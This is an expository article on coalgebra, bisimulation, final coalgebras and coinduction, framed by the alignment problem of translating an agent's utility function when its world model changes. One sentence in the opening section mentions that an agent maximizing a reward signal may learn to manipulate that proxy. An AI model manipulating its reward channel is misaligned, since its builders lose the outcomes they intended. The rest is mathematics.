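# Coalgebra, bisimulation and category theory as general accounts of behavior

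## Systems, coalgebras and the problem of a changed world model

Coalgebra is a branch of mathematics about systems that have states, such as automata, computer programs and random processes. It describes a system by what an observer can see of each state in a single step, and derives from this a general account of when two states behave alike. Two models can describe the same world with different states, and the account bears on when a state of one model counts as the same as a state of the other, and on whether a person can restate a goal from one model in terms of the other.

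The question about goals comes up in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers intend. An artificial agent plans with a world model, which represents the states of its environment, how they change and how they appear to the agent. Its goal may be a utility function, which assigns a number to each state of that model. If the agent replaces the model with a more accurate one, the old utility function is still defined only on the old states, so it does not rank the new ones. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis ("ontology" here means the world model). The agent has to resolve it before it can plan towards its goal.

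De Blanc's example is an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In the classical model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to write down. A quantum model may not refer to atoms at all, and then the utility function has nothing to apply to.

One way around the problem is to define the goal on the agent's perceptions, which stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximizing the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. The alternative is to translate the goal from the old model's states to the new model's states. De Blanc's procedure for this is based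 on the notion of bisimulation from computer science, a way of matching the states of two systems by their behavior. Coalgebra is the general theory of bisimulation.

### Categories, functors and coalgebras

The theory needs a little category theory. A category consists of objects and arrows from one object to another. Arrows f: X → Y and g: Y → Z compose into an arrow g ∘ f: X → Z. Composition is associative, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f, and each object X has an identity arrow id_X that changes nothing when composed with another arrow. In the category Set, the objects are sets, the arrows are functions, and composing means applying one function after another.

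A functor F from Set to Set is a rule that turns sets into sets and functions into functions. It sends each set X to a set F(X) and each function f: X → Y to a function F(f): F(X) → F(Y), and it respects identities and composition:

F(id_X) = id_F(X) and F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f).

In coalgebra, a functor F determines the type of a system. Hausmann and Schröder (2022), in *Coalgebraic Satisfiability Checking for Arithmetic μ-Calculi*, suggest thinking of F(X) as consisting of some sort of collections of elements of X. If X is the set of states, such a collection might be a plain set of possible next states or a set of next states with probabilities attached.

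A coalgebra of type F is a set X of states together with a function α: X → F(X). For each state, the function gives what can be observed in that state and where the system can go next. *Universal coalgebra* (Rutten, 2000) treats "coalgebra" and "system" as synonyms. The prefix "co-" indicates that the function's direction is reversed. An algebra has a function F(X) → X, which builds elements out of other elements, as putting a letter in front of a word makes a longer word. A coalgebra takes a state apart, as one splits an infinite sequence into its first entry and the rest.

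Gumm's *State Based Systems Are Coalgebras* starts with a box that has a display and two buttons. Pressing "h" displays a natural number, and pressing "t" moves the box to its next state without displaying anything. If X is the set of states and N is the set of natural numbers, the box is a function X → N × X that maps each state to its number and the next state. Gumm gives a box with eight states, of which three display 42, three display 17 and two display 33. Every 42-state moves to a 17-state and every 17-state to a 42-state, so no sequence of button presses can distinguish between the 42-states or between the 17-states. The two 33-states differ because one moves to a 17-state and the other to a 42-state, so the eight states have only four distinct behaviors.

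To compare systems one needs maps between them. Let (X, α) and (Y, β) be two coalgebras of the same type F. A homomorphism from the first to the second is a function f: X → Y that gives the same result whether one applies it before or after a step:

F(f) ∘ α = β ∘ f.

Mathematicians draw the condition as a square, in which both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right must agree:

```
   X  ----- f ----->   Y
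   |                   |
   α                   β
   |                   |
   v                   v
 F(X) --- F(f) --->  F(Y)
```

Identity functions and composites of homomorphisms are homomorphisms, so the systems of one type and their homomorphisms form a category.

Another of Gumm's examples, a bank account, illustrates the condition. A customer can see the balance and can add or subtract money. Suppose the bank rewrites the program so that each account also stores a hidden count of its transactions. The new program has many more states, but the function that discards the count is still a homomorphism from the new program to the old one. It leaves the displayed balance unchanged, and discarding the count before a transaction gives the same result as discarding it afterward. The old program therefore still describes everything the customer can see and do.

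### Four types of system

Four functors cover most of the systems that matter for comparing world models. In the table, A is a set of input letters, labels or actions, O is a set of outputs, R is the set of real numbers, and 2 is the set {0, 1}. X^A is the set of functions from A to X, P(X) is the set of subsets of X, and D(X) is the set of discrete probability distributions on X.

| System | F(X) | What one step shows |
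|---|---|---|
| Deterministic automaton | 2 × X^A | whether the state is accepting, and the one next state for each input letter |
| Labeled transition system | P(A × X) | a set of possible moves, each with a label and a next state |
| Markov chain with output | O × D(X) | an output, and the probability of each next state |
| Markov decision process | (R × D(X))^A | for each action, a reward and the probability of each next state |

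A deterministic automaton reads a word letter by letter and accepts it if it finishes in an accepting state. A labeled transition system is nondeterministic. Several moves may be possible, even several with the same label, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs. Markov decision processes are the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Papers differ in where they place the reward. *Expressivity of bisimulation pseudometrics over analytic state spaces* (Luckhardt, Beohar and Kupke, 2025) attaches one to each pair of state and action, as in the table, but uses measurable spaces and keeps rewards between 0 and 1. According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), Feys and colleagues used R × D(X)^A in 2018, with one reward for each state whatever the action. Their version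 is the special case of the table's in which all the actions in a state have the same reward.

A functor must also act on functions, and this action determines how to translate the outcome of a step. Given f: X → Y, the automaton functor leaves the accepting bit unchanged and applies f to each next state. The functor for transition systems replaces each move (a, x) in the set with (a, f(x)). For distributions, D(f) assigns each state y in Y the total probability that the old distribution gave to the states f sends to y.

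Putting these actions into the homomorphism square gives a concrete condition for each type. For automata, f must send accepting states to accepting states and non-accepting states to non-accepting ones, and reading a letter must commute with f. For transition systems, Rutten spells out two requirements. First, if x can move to x′ under label a, then f(x) can move to f(x′) under a. Second, if f(x) can move to some y under a, then x can move under a to some x′ with f(x′) = y. Maps between graphs usually have to meet only the first requirement. The second rules out moves from f(x) that x cannot match.

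Rutten also gives a case in which the functor's action on functions matters. In what he calls a hyper system, a step leads from a state to a set of states, without settling which member of the set comes next, and several such sets may be available. One can define how the functor acts on these sets of sets through images or through inverse images. The sets F(X) are the same either way, but the two choices lead to rather different notions of homomorphism and bisimulation. To define a type of system, one therefore has to specify both what can be observed at each step and how those observations change when states merge.

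### Bisimulation and behavioral equivalence

There can be a homomorphism from one system to another but none in the opposite direction. Rutten describes a system with infinitely many states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, in which each sᵢ can move to sᵢ₊₁ under label b or to a dead end under label a. A second system has a single state t that can return to itself under b or move to a dead end under a. The map that sends every sᵢ to t and every dead end in the first system to the dead end in the second is a homomorphism. There is no homomorphism from the second system to the first, because t has a b-loop and no sᵢ has one. Yet each sᵢ behaves as t does, and a symmetric notion of sameness should capture that.

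For transition systems the symmetric notion is bisimulation. A relation ~ between the states of two systems is a bisimulation if, whenever x ~ y, two conditions hold:

1. for every move from x to x′ under a label a, there is a move from y to some y′ under a with x′ ~ y′;
2. for every move from y to y′ under a label a, there is a move from x to some x′ under a with x′ ~ y′.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains the pair. If states also have outputs, bisimilar states must have the same output. To prove that two states are bisimilar, one writes down a set of pairs that includes them and checks each pair only one step ahead. Rutten proves that a function f between two systems is a homomorphism exactly when the pairs (x, f(x)) form a bisimulation, so homomorphisms are a special case of bisimulations.

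Bisimulation is stricter than comparing the sequences of observations that two systems can produce. Gumm draws two systems that both start in a state displaying p, move to a state displaying q, and end in a state displaying r or s. In the first system, the starting state can move to either of two q-states, one leading only to r and the other only to s. The second system has a single q-state that can lead to either. Both systems can produce exactly the sequences p, q, r and p, q, s. Their starting states are still not bisimilar, because the single q-state can move to both r and s, and neither q-state in the first system can match both moves. The systems differ in whether the ending is already settled when q appears, which would matter to an agent that could act after seeing q.

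The idea grew out of attempts to prove programs correct. In a 1970 memo, Robin Milner, then at Swansea, compared a program that stores its data in an efficient but unnatural form with the more natural program its author had in mind, and set out to show how the real program simulates "the ideal program that never got written". The blog post *where simulation came from* (2025) transcribes the opening of the memo and quotes the historian of the subject, Davide Sangiorgi, who credits Milner's early papers with the technique of checking pairs one at a time. Simulation runs in only one direction, but Milner later defined a two-way equivalence for concurrent processes. In 1981 David Park, who was staying at Milner's house, saw that this equivalence ought to be the largest relation satisfying the matching conditions, which meant that processes could be proved equivalent by the same pair-by-pair technique.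 *Origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2011) recounts that modal logicians and set theorists arrived at the same notion at roughly the same time, all of them looking for something between homomorphism and isomorphism.

The set theory in turn influenced computer science. Turi and Rutten (1998), in *On the foundations of final coalgebra semantics*, quote the logician Peter Aczel on how reading Milner prompted his interest in non-well-founded sets. Take a program that performs an action a and then becomes itself again. If the meaning of a program is the set of its possible moves, the meaning m of this one satisfies m = {(a, m)}, and the standard axiom of foundation forbids such circular sets. In 1988 Aczel replaced the axiom with one that permits them. *Processes as terms* explains the replacement as treating sets as graphs, with two sets equal when their graphs are bisimilar.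 A year later Aczel and Nax Mendler defined bisimulation for an arbitrary functor as a relation that itself carries a coalgebra structure, such that the map from each pair to either of its members is a homomorphism. Rutten's *Universal coalgebra* gathered these results into one theory. He modeled it on universal algebra, the general study of structures such as groups and rings. Rutten wrote that nobody gets deep insights about groups from universal algebra, and that universal coalgebra will not lead to difficult theorems about specific types of system either. He expected it to clear away routine detail and reveal similarities between systems that look different. People who hope to use it on world models should probably expect the same, with the difficult results still coming from the study of particular models.

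The definition of bisimulation has to change for probabilistic systems, because matching moves one by one is too strict. Panangaden (2015) gives an example in *Probabilistic Bisimulation*. From state t₀, action a leads with probability 1/3 to a dead end and with probability 2/3 to a state that can perform b. From state s₀, action a leads with probability 1/3 to a dead end and with probability 1/3 to each of two separate states that can perform b. No single move from s₀ has probability 2/3, but the two states that can perform b behave alike, so their probabilities should be added, which gives the same 2/3 as from t₀.

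Kim Larsen and Arne Skou built this addition into their definition around 1990. An equivalence relation ~ on the states of a finite probabilistic system is a bisimulation if, whenever x ~ y, then for every action a and every equivalence class C,

the sum over z in C of P(x, a, z) = the sum over z in C of P(y, a, z),

where P(x, a, z) is the probability that action a takes x to z. For a Markov chain with output one drops the action and adds the condition that x and y have the same output. Larsen and Skou did not use functors. Erik de Vink and Jan Rutten, in *Bisimulation for probabilistic transition systems*, showed that their notion coincides with Aczel and Mendler's general one when the functor is that of probability distributions. This is decent evidence for the general definition, since its instance for probabilities agrees with what specialists had worked out on other grounds.

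Another general notion of sameness, behavioral equivalence, is better suited to comparing models. Let x be a state of (X, α) and y a state of (Y, β). They are behaviorally equivalent if there is a third system (Z, γ) of the same type, with homomorphisms f: X → Z and g: Y → Z, such that f(x) = g(y). Behavioral equivalence and bisimilarity coincide for the four functors in the table, but they differ for some others.

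The third system is needed because equivalent states can belong to two systems with no homomorphism between them. Suppose one bank program keeps a hidden flag that flips at every transaction, and another keeps a hidden counter that cycles through three values. There is no homomorphism in either direction, because two transactions of zero return the first program to its starting state, while the second needs three. But both programs map onto the plain account by forgetting the extra variable, so two accounts with the same balance are behaviorally equivalent. Two models can therefore be compared even if neither is a refinement of the other. For some types of system, a single third system, the final coalgebra, works for every comparison.

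Behavioral equivalence also depends heavily on the choice of functor. A Markov chain with no output, for example, is a coalgebra for D alone. If all its states are merged into one, the square commutes whatever the original probabilities were, because a one-element set has only one probability distribution. All the states of all such chains are therefore behaviorally equivalent. Differences in probability count only if they eventually lead to a difference in something observable.

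### Merging two states of a Markov chain

A chain with three states is enough to see the definitions at work. States a and b output 0 and state c outputs 1. From a the chain moves to b or to c, each with probability 1/2. From b it moves to a or to c, each with probability 1/2. From c it stays at c. As a coalgebra for O × D(X), with O = {0, 1}:

- α(a) = (0, ½ b + ½ c)
- α(b) = (0, ½ a + ½ c)
- α(c) = (1, c)

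Here ½ b + ½ c stands for the distribution that gives b and c probability 1/2 each, and c alone stands for the one that gives c probability 1. The smaller model has two states, u and v, with steps β(u) = (0, ½ u + ½ v) and β(v) = (1, v). The map f sends a and b to u, and c to v. To check whether f is a homomorphism, we follow both routes around the square from each of the three states and compare the results.

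| State | Step with α, then translate | Translate with f, then step with β |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0, ½ b + ½ c) becomes (0, ½ u + ½ v) | a becomes u, and β(u) = (0, ½ u + ½ v) |
| b | (0, ½ a + ½ c) becomes (0, ½ u + ½ v) | b becomes u, and β(u) = (0, ½ u + ½ v) |
| c | (1, c) becomes (1, v) | c becomes v, and β(v) = (1, v) |

The routes agree in every row, so f is a homomorphism. Since f(a) = f(b), the states a and b are behaviorally equivalent. (The definition allows both homomorphisms to be f and both systems to be the original chain.) The states a and b also satisfy Larsen and Skou's condition, because the classes are {a, b} and {c}, and the chain enters each class with probability 1/2 from either state. The distributions over individual states differ, since b can move to a and a cannot move to itself, but they agree once the probabilities of equivalent states are added. From either state,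 the probability that the output is still 0 after n steps is (1/2)^n.

No homomorphism can merge c with the others, because the merged state would have to output both 0 and 1. Merging a and b depends on the exact transition probabilities. If b moved to a with probability 2/3 and to c with probability 1/3, the row for b would require β(u) to be (0, ⅔ u + ⅓ v) while the row for a still required (0, ½ u + ½ v), so a and b could not be merged. A discrepancy of one part in a million would also block the merger, which is a difficulty for models that an agent has estimated from data.

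The map f also determines which goals translate exactly between the two models. Any utility function V on the small model gives a utility function V ∘ f on the large model, which translates a state by f and then looks up its utility under V. A utility function on {a, b, c} carries over to the small model only if it gives a and b the same value. An agent that wants the chain to be in c can adopt the two-state model and want it to be in v instead. But an agent that wants the chain to be in a, and not in b, cannot express this goal in terms of u and v, even though the small model predicts every output as well as the large one. If the designers had made the output distinguish a from b, no homomorphism could have merged them, and the goal would have kept its meaning.

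## Deterministic automata and the space of all their behaviors

Showing that two states are behaviorally equivalent means mapping both to the same state of a third system, but the definition doesn't include a way to find that system. For deterministic automata, the same system works for every comparison. Its states are the languages over an alphabet A, where a language is any set of finite words with letters from A, and 𝓛 denotes the set of all such languages.

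To turn 𝓛 into an automaton, we need an accepting bit for each language and a next state for each letter. A language L is an accepting state if it contains the empty word ε. Its next state under the letter a is the derivative

L_a = {v : av ∈ L},

which keeps the words of L that start with a and removes that first letter. If L = {a, ab, ba}, then L_a = {ε, b} and L_b = {a}, so L_a is accepting while L and L_b are not. Starting at L and reading a word w leads to an accepting state exactly when w is in L.

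A final coalgebra for a functor F is a coalgebra that receives exactly one homomorphism from every coalgebra of type F. Rutten gives 𝓛 as the final coalgebra for the automaton functor 2 × X^A. For any automaton, let ℓ(x) be the set of words it accepts from state x. State x is accepting exactly when ε is in ℓ(x). If x moves to x_a under the letter a, the automaton accepts v from x_a exactly when it accepts av from x, so ℓ(x_a) = ℓ(x)_a. These two facts make ℓ a homomorphism.

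Now let h be any homomorphism from the automaton to 𝓛. By induction on the length of w, we can show that w is in h(x) exactly when the automaton accepts w from x. For ε this holds because h preserves the accepting bit. For a longer word av, each of the following statements is equivalent to the next:

1. av is in h(x);
2. v is in h(x)_a, by the definition of the derivative;
3. v is in h(x_a), because h commutes with reading a letter;
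4. the automaton accepts v from x_a, by the induction hypothesis;
5. the automaton accepts av from x.

So h = ℓ, and each state's only image in 𝓛 is the language it accepts. The argument also works for automata with infinitely many states.

### Equivalent states have the same image

Let P be a final coalgebra of any type, and write !_X for the unique homomorphism from a system X to P. If !_X(x) = !_Y(y), then x and y are behaviorally equivalent, with P as the third system. Conversely, suppose that homomorphisms f: X → Z and g: Y → Z send x and y to the same state of some Z. The composite !_Z ∘ f is a homomorphism from X to P, so it must be !_X, and for the same reason !_Z ∘ g is !_Y. Therefore

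!_X(x) = !_Z(f(x)) = !_Z(g(y)) = !_Y(y).

Two states are equivalent exactly when they have the same image in the final coalgebra. *Graded Monad Coalgebras for Continuous-Time Transition Systems* (2026) describes the final coalgebra as the object "in which all possible behaviours of a system materialize".

A goal defined once on P therefore applies to every model of the type, so it can still be used after a change of world model. A utility function V on P gives the utility function V ∘ !_X on any model X, and equivalent states of different models receive the same value.

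Rutten's paper describes the final coalgebras of several simple functors. Here 1 is a one-element set, + is disjoint union, and O is a set of outputs.

| F(X) | Final coalgebra | Image of a state |
|---|---|---|
| X | a one-element set | the same for every state, since nothing is observable |
| 1 + X | the natural numbers together with ∞ | the number of steps before the system stops |
| A × X | infinite sequences over A | the outputs in order |
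| O × X^A | functions from words over A to O | the output after each input word |

Gumm's box with a display has the type N × X, so its final coalgebra consists of infinite sequences of numbers. The box's eight states map to four of these sequences: 42, 17, 42, 17, …; 17, 42, 17, 42, …; and the same two with a 33 in front.

### The minimal automaton of one language

The minimal automaton of a language is usually far smaller than the final coalgebra, though expositions sometimes confuse the two. For example, an automaton over {a, b} might have states p, q and r, with p and r accepting. The letter a takes p to q, q to r, and r to q, and the letter b changes nothing. From p or r, the automaton accepts the language E of words with an even number of a's, and from q it accepts the language D of words with an odd number. The map ℓ merges p with r, and its image is a two-state automaton in which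 a switches between E and D.

This two-state automaton is the minimal automaton of E. It consists of the states of 𝓛 that can be reached from E by taking derivatives. 𝓛 has uncountably many states and contains a minimal automaton for every language. Some of these automata are infinite. For example, the minimal automaton for the language of all words aⁿbⁿ has infinitely many states, because the shortest word left after removing k initial a's is bᵏ, so the derivative is different for every k.

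In both systems, distinct states always behave differently, which may explain the confusion. Rutten calls such systems simple, and proves that a system is simple exactly when every other system has at most one homomorphism into it. For a system to be a final coalgebra, every other system must also have at least one homomorphism into it. The two-state automaton fails this requirement because a state that accepts only the word ab has no image in it.

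### Lambek's lemma

The step function of a final coalgebra is always a bijection. This is Lambek's lemma, after the mathematician Joachim Lambek. Let π: P → F(P) be the final coalgebra. Applying F to π gives a function F(π): F(P) → F(F(P)), so F(P) is itself a coalgebra of type F. By finality there is a unique homomorphism f: F(P) → P, which means that

π ∘ f = F(f) ∘ F(π).

The function π is also a homomorphism, from P to F(P), since both routes around its square are F(π) ∘ π. So f ∘ π is a homomorphism from P to itself. The identity is another, and finality allows only one, so f ∘ π = id. Substituting this into the equation above gives

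π ∘ f = F(f) ∘ F(π) = F(f ∘ π) = F(id) = id.

Hence f is the inverse of π. ∎

By the lemma, a language over {a, b} amounts to a bit and two languages. For any bit and any languages K and M, exactly one language L has that bit and satisfies L_a = K and L_b = M.

The converse of the lemma is false. The map that sends 0 to the extra element and every other number to its predecessor is a bijection from the natural numbers N to 1 + N. But N with this map is not final for 1 + X, because a system that never stops has no image in it. The final coalgebra has an additional element ∞ to represent this behavior.

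### Coinduction

Finality lets one define functions and prove equations, and both methods are called coinduction. Because every system has a homomorphism into P, one can define a function from a set S to P by specifying a single step S → F(S). Because this homomorphism is unique, bisimilar elements of P are equal. If R is a bisimulation on P, then by Aczel and Mendler's definition the maps that send each pair to its first and second members are homomorphisms from R to P. These two maps are equal by finality, so every pair in R has the form (p, p).

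Streams, the infinite sequences over A, show how this works in practice. Write head(s) for the first entry of s and tail(s) for the rest. The function zip merges two streams by taking entries from each in turn, even keeps the entries at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and odd keeps the others:

- head(zip(s, t)) = head(s) and tail(zip(s, t)) = zip(t, tail(s));
- head(even(s)) = head(s) and tail(even(s)) = even(tail(tail(s)));
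- odd(s) = even(tail(s)).

The first two lines are coinductive definitions. For zip, S is the set of pairs of streams, and the step sends (s, t) to the entry head(s) and the new pair (t, tail(s)).

Splitting a stream and merging the halves should return the original, so that zip(even(s), odd(s)) = s for every stream s. To prove it, let R be the relation that contains, for every stream s, the pair

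(zip(even(s), odd(s)), s).

A relation between streams is a bisimulation if related streams have equal heads and related tails. The heads agree:

head(zip(even(s), odd(s))) = head(even(s)) = head(s).

For the tails, we apply the definitions one at a time:

tail(zip(even(s), odd(s)))
= zip(odd(s), tail(even(s)))
= zip(even(tail(s)), even(tail(tail(s))))
= zip(even(tail(s)), odd(tail(s))).

The other tail is tail(s). The two tails are therefore the pair that R contains for the stream tail(s), so R is a bisimulation. By coinduction, the members of each pair are equal. ∎

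Choosing the relation can take more thought. Rutten proves that zip(aaa…, bbb…), which merges the two constant streams, equals ababab…. The relation containing only this pair of streams is not a bisimulation, because it lacks the pair of their tails, zip(bbb…, aaa…) and bababa…. Adding that pair is enough, since its tails are the original pair.

Rutten also explains how coinduction mirrors induction. Induction works for the natural numbers because no proper subset contains 0 and is closed under adding 1. Coinduction works for a final coalgebra because the coalgebra is simple, meaning that no homomorphism from it can merge two distinct states.

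Plante, Paul and colleagues (2027), in *Proof Repair and (Co)algebra Equivalences*, machine-checked the coinduction principle in Cubical Agda, a language for writing computer-verified proofs. They study what happens to existing programs and proofs when a programmer replaces one data type with another. In their example, one type of streams has separate operations for head and tail, while the other has a single operation that returns both. Both types are final for A × X, and finality determines the map between them. Plante and colleagues use this to carry over to the second type a program that puts an entry in front of a stream and a proof that every stream equals its head put in front of its tail. The new versions no longer mention the first type.

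That completely solves a small translation problem, but it requires both representations to be final for the same functor. A world model usually isn't final, because it contains only some of the possible behaviors and may have several states for the same behavior. Plante and colleagues show that the map into a final coalgebra is unique as a function. In their setting, the proof that this map is a homomorphism is also a mathematical object, and nobody has shown that this proof is unique for Agda's built-in coinductive types in general.

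### Types of system without a final coalgebra

The simplest functor with no final coalgebra is the powerset functor P(X), the type of nondeterministic systems without labels. If Z were its final coalgebra, Lambek's lemma would give a bijection g from Z to the set of subsets of Z. Cantor's argument rules this out. Let C be the set of all z in Z that are not members of g(z). If C = g(c) for some c, then c is in C exactly when it is not in C. So g maps no element of Z to C and is not a bijection. Labeled transition systems with at least one label have no final coalgebra for the same reason. *Coalgebra for True Concurrency* (2026) reports the same failure for sets whose elements carry labels. In that setting, a form of deterministic automaton still has a final coalgebra, made of functions from input sequences to outputs.

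Bisimulation and behavioral equivalence are still defined for these systems. Homomorphisms map any two equivalent states to the same state in some third system, but no single third system works for every comparison.

The usual fix is to limit branching. If every state has only finitely many moves, a system can reach only finitely many states from a given state in n steps, and so at most countably many in total. Rutten's general condition is that the functor be bounded, which means that some fixed set is at least as large as the set of states reachable from any one state of any system of the type.

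He motivates the condition by trying to take the disjoint union of all systems of the type and merge bisimilar states, which fails because there are too many systems for their union to be a set. With a bounded functor, the construction works if we use only the systems whose states come from the fixed set, because every state of every system behaves like a state of one of these. The functor for discrete probability distributions is also bounded, since each distribution gives positive probability to at most countably many states. Continuous state spaces need a separate construction with measurable spaces.

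Aczel's repair keeps unlimited branching but drops the requirement that the final coalgebra be a set. A class is a collection that may be too large to be a set. Aczel replaced the powerset with an operation that sends a class to the class of all sets contained in it. Cantor's argument no longer gives a contradiction, because the collection C may be too large to be a set, and then g doesn't have to reach it. Under Aczel's axiom for non-well-founded sets, the class of all sets is a final coalgebra, so this space of behaviors is too large to be an ordinary system. A state maps to the set of the images of its possible next states, and a state that can only return to itself maps to the set Ω = {Ω}.

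### Approximating the final coalgebra

One can also try to build the final coalgebra from below, starting with a one-element set and applying the functor repeatedly:

1 ← F(1) ← F(F(1)) ← F(F(F(1))) ← …

The first arrow is the only function from F(1) to 1, and applying F to each arrow gives the next. An element of Fⁿ(1) represents a possible result of n steps of observation. For automata, it specifies whether each word of fewer than n letters is accepted. With a two-letter alphabet, there are 1, 3 and 7 words of fewer than 1, 2 and 3 letters, so F(1), F²(1) and F³(1) have 2, 8 and 128 elements. Each arrow discards the information about the longest words.

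The limit of the sequence is the set of all infinite lists (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) with xₙ in Fⁿ(1) such that each arrow sends xₙ₊₁ to xₙ. For automata, such a list determines whether each word is accepted, so the limit is 𝓛. If applying F once more leaves the limit unchanged up to isomorphism, the limit is the final coalgebra and the construction stops after ω steps, one for each natural number. Rutten states that this happens for every functor built from constants, the identity, sums, products and powers X^A.

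For finitely branching systems, the limit after ω steps is larger than the space of all behaviors. Suppose one state has infinitely many separate paths, one of each finite length, and a second state has the same paths plus one that never ends. After n steps of observation, the endless path looks like a path of length n, so the two states agree at every finite stage. They are not bisimilar, because no finite path can match the endless one. The limit contains an element for the behavior they share at every finite stage, but no state of a finitely branching system has that behavior.

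A second infinite round of applying F removes such elements. Its first step keeps only the behaviors that have finitely many different continuations at the start, its second step also requires finitely many after one move, and so on. James Worrell stated this description using trees, and Adámek, Milius and Moss (2023) give a full proof in *Terminal Coalgebras in Countably Many Steps*. Worrell also proved that two infinite rounds, or ω + ω steps, are enough for every functor F on sets in which each element of F(X) involves only finitely many elements of X. Since the second round only removes elements, states of finitely branching systems are equivalent if they agree at every finite stage.

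The construction can take much longer, and for the full powerset it never stops. Adámek and colleagues cite a result that the construction takes α + ω steps when each state has fewer than α next states, where α is an infinite cardinal.

Adámek and colleagues extend Worrell's bound beyond plain sets. For vector spaces over a field, two infinite rounds are again enough for every functor that satisfies the same finiteness condition. For graphs and partially ordered sets, they are enough if the functor also preserves certain intersections. The case of abelian groups, in which one can add and subtract states and the maps must respect addition, remained open until Flynn-Connolly, Basold and Ford (2026) showed in *Final coalgebras over R-modules* that two rounds are not always enough. They give a functor that satisfies the finiteness condition but for which the construction is still changing after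 ω + ω steps. One part of the functor stays at zero throughout the first infinite round and becomes nonzero only when the limit introduces elements that never give zero when multiplied by a nonzero integer. They also prove that, under further conditions on the functor, three infinite rounds are enough for abelian groups.

### Final coalgebras and imitation games

In *Universal Imitation Games*, Mahadevan (2024) uses category theory to generalize Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator has to decide from a conversation whether a participant is a human or a machine. When the participants don't change, he compares them by the arrows that connect each to other objects, and he interprets these arrows as measurements. In his dynamic games, a learner imitates a teacher. He associates passive learning from examples with induction, and learning by experiment, including reinforcement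 learning, with coinduction over final coalgebras. He also uses final coalgebras to define a version of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler descriptions.

The final coalgebra can also be interpreted as a standard for comparing participants, where a participant is a deterministic system that receives questions from a set A and gives answers from a set O. Its type is O × X^A, and its image in the final coalgebra is a function from sequences of questions to answers. No interrogation can distinguish two participants with the same function. In practice, participants with different functions may also go undistinguished, if they differ only on a sequence that nobody tries. An interrogator who can't restart the participant learns only the answers along a single sequence of questions, which is less information than an element of Fⁿ(1) contains.

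## A system on which the definitions of bisimulation disagree

For some types of system, bisimilarity and behavioral equivalence differ, so the choice between them affects which states of two models count as the same. In *Relating Coalgebraic Notions of Bisimulation*, Staton (2011) compares four definitions that apply to any functor. All four give ordinary bisimilarity for labeled transition systems, but they can disagree on other types of system, even one with only two states.

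### Four definitions

Let (X, α) and (Y, β) be systems of type F, and let R be a relation between their states, regarded as a set of pairs (x, y). The functions π₁ and π₂ send each pair in R to its first and second member, respectively.

1. R is an Aczel–Mendler bisimulation if some function ρ: R → F(R) turns R into a system for which π₁ and π₂ are homomorphisms.
2. R is a Hermida–Jacobs bisimulation, after Claudio Hermida and Bart Jacobs, if every pair (x, y) in R has a witness. A witness is an element w of F(R) with F(π₁)(w) = α(x) and F(π₂)(w) = β(y).
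3. R is a precongruence, a notion also due to Aczel and Mendler, if related states take the same step once we merge them. Let Z be the set formed from X and Y by merging x with y for each pair in R, and let i: X → Z and j: Y → Z send each state to its place in Z. The condition is that F(i)(α(x)) = F(j)(β(y)) for every pair in R.
4. R is a kernel bisimulation if there are homomorphisms f and g from X and Y into some third system such that R contains exactly the pairs with f(x) = g(y).

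An Aczel–Mendler bisimulation R gives two homomorphisms out of R, which form a span, X ← R → Y. A kernel bisimulation comes from a cospan, X → Z ← Y. Two states are behaviorally equivalent exactly when some kernel bisimulation relates them.

The Hermida–Jacobs definition uses relation lifting, which turns a relation R between X and Y into one between F(X) and F(Y). The lifted relation holds between u and v if some w in F(R) projects to both. For a transition system, w is a set whose elements each consist of a label a and a pair (x′, y′) in R. Each element matches a move labeled a from x to x′ with a move labeled a from y to y′. Every move from x and every move from y must appear in w, which gives the two matching conditions of ordinary bisimulation.

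On sets, Aczel–Mendler and Hermida–Jacobs bisimulations are the same relations. If every pair (x, y) in R has a witness, we can use the axiom of choice to pick one as ρ(x, y), even when R is infinite.

Every Hermida–Jacobs bisimulation is also a precongruence. If w is a witness for (x, y), then

F(i)(α(x)) = F(i ∘ π₁)(w) = F(j ∘ π₂)(w) = F(j)(β(y)),

because i ∘ π₁ and j ∘ π₂ are the same function on R. A precongruence, in turn, always lies inside some kernel bisimulation. To see this, give each element of Z the step of any state that was merged into it. The precongruence condition guarantees that all those states give the same result, so Z becomes a system and i and j become homomorphisms. States that are bisimilar under any of the definitions are therefore behaviorally equivalent, whatever the functor. The converse can fail.

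### Triples with at most two distinct entries

Staton notes that Aczel and Mendler already had a functor on sets with a precongruence that is not an Aczel–Mendler bisimulation. Gumm's *Elements of the General Theory of Coalgebras* works through an example small enough to check by hand. Let F(X) be the set of triples of elements of X with at most two distinct entries, and let F(f) apply f to each entry. Applying a function cannot increase the number of distinct entries, so F is a functor. A system of this type is like a box with three buttons and no display, where in each state at least two buttons lead to the same next state.

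Gumm's system has the states 0 and 1, with

c(0) = (0, 0, 1) and c(1) = (1, 0, 0).

A second system has a single state ∗ and the step (∗, ∗, ∗). The map that sends 0 and 1 to ∗ is a homomorphism, since translating either triple gives (∗, ∗, ∗). So 0 and 1 are behaviorally equivalent, as expected of a box that never displays anything.

Now suppose that an Aczel–Mendler bisimulation R contains the pair (0, 1). Then ρ(0, 1) is a triple of pairs. Its first members have to be 0, 0, 1 in that order, and its second members have to be 1, 0, 0. Only one triple fits:

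((0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0)).

It has three distinct entries, so it is not in F(R), whatever other pairs R contains. Therefore no Aczel–Mendler bisimulation relates 0 to 1. The same argument rules out the pair (1, 0), so bisimilarity on this system is equality, while behavioral equivalence relates every state to every other.

The restriction to two distinct entries prevents the match. If we read c as a system of type X³, which allows all triples, the states and their steps stay the same, but the candidate becomes a valid witness and 0 and 1 are bisimilar.

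The three pairs in the candidate, taken as a relation {(0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0)} between two copies of the system, also separate the other definitions. The relation is a precongruence, because merging related states leaves a single element, and F of a one-element set has only one element. It is not a Hermida–Jacobs bisimulation, because (0, 1) has no witness. It is not a kernel bisimulation either, because any f and g that agree on these three pairs also agree on (1, 1).

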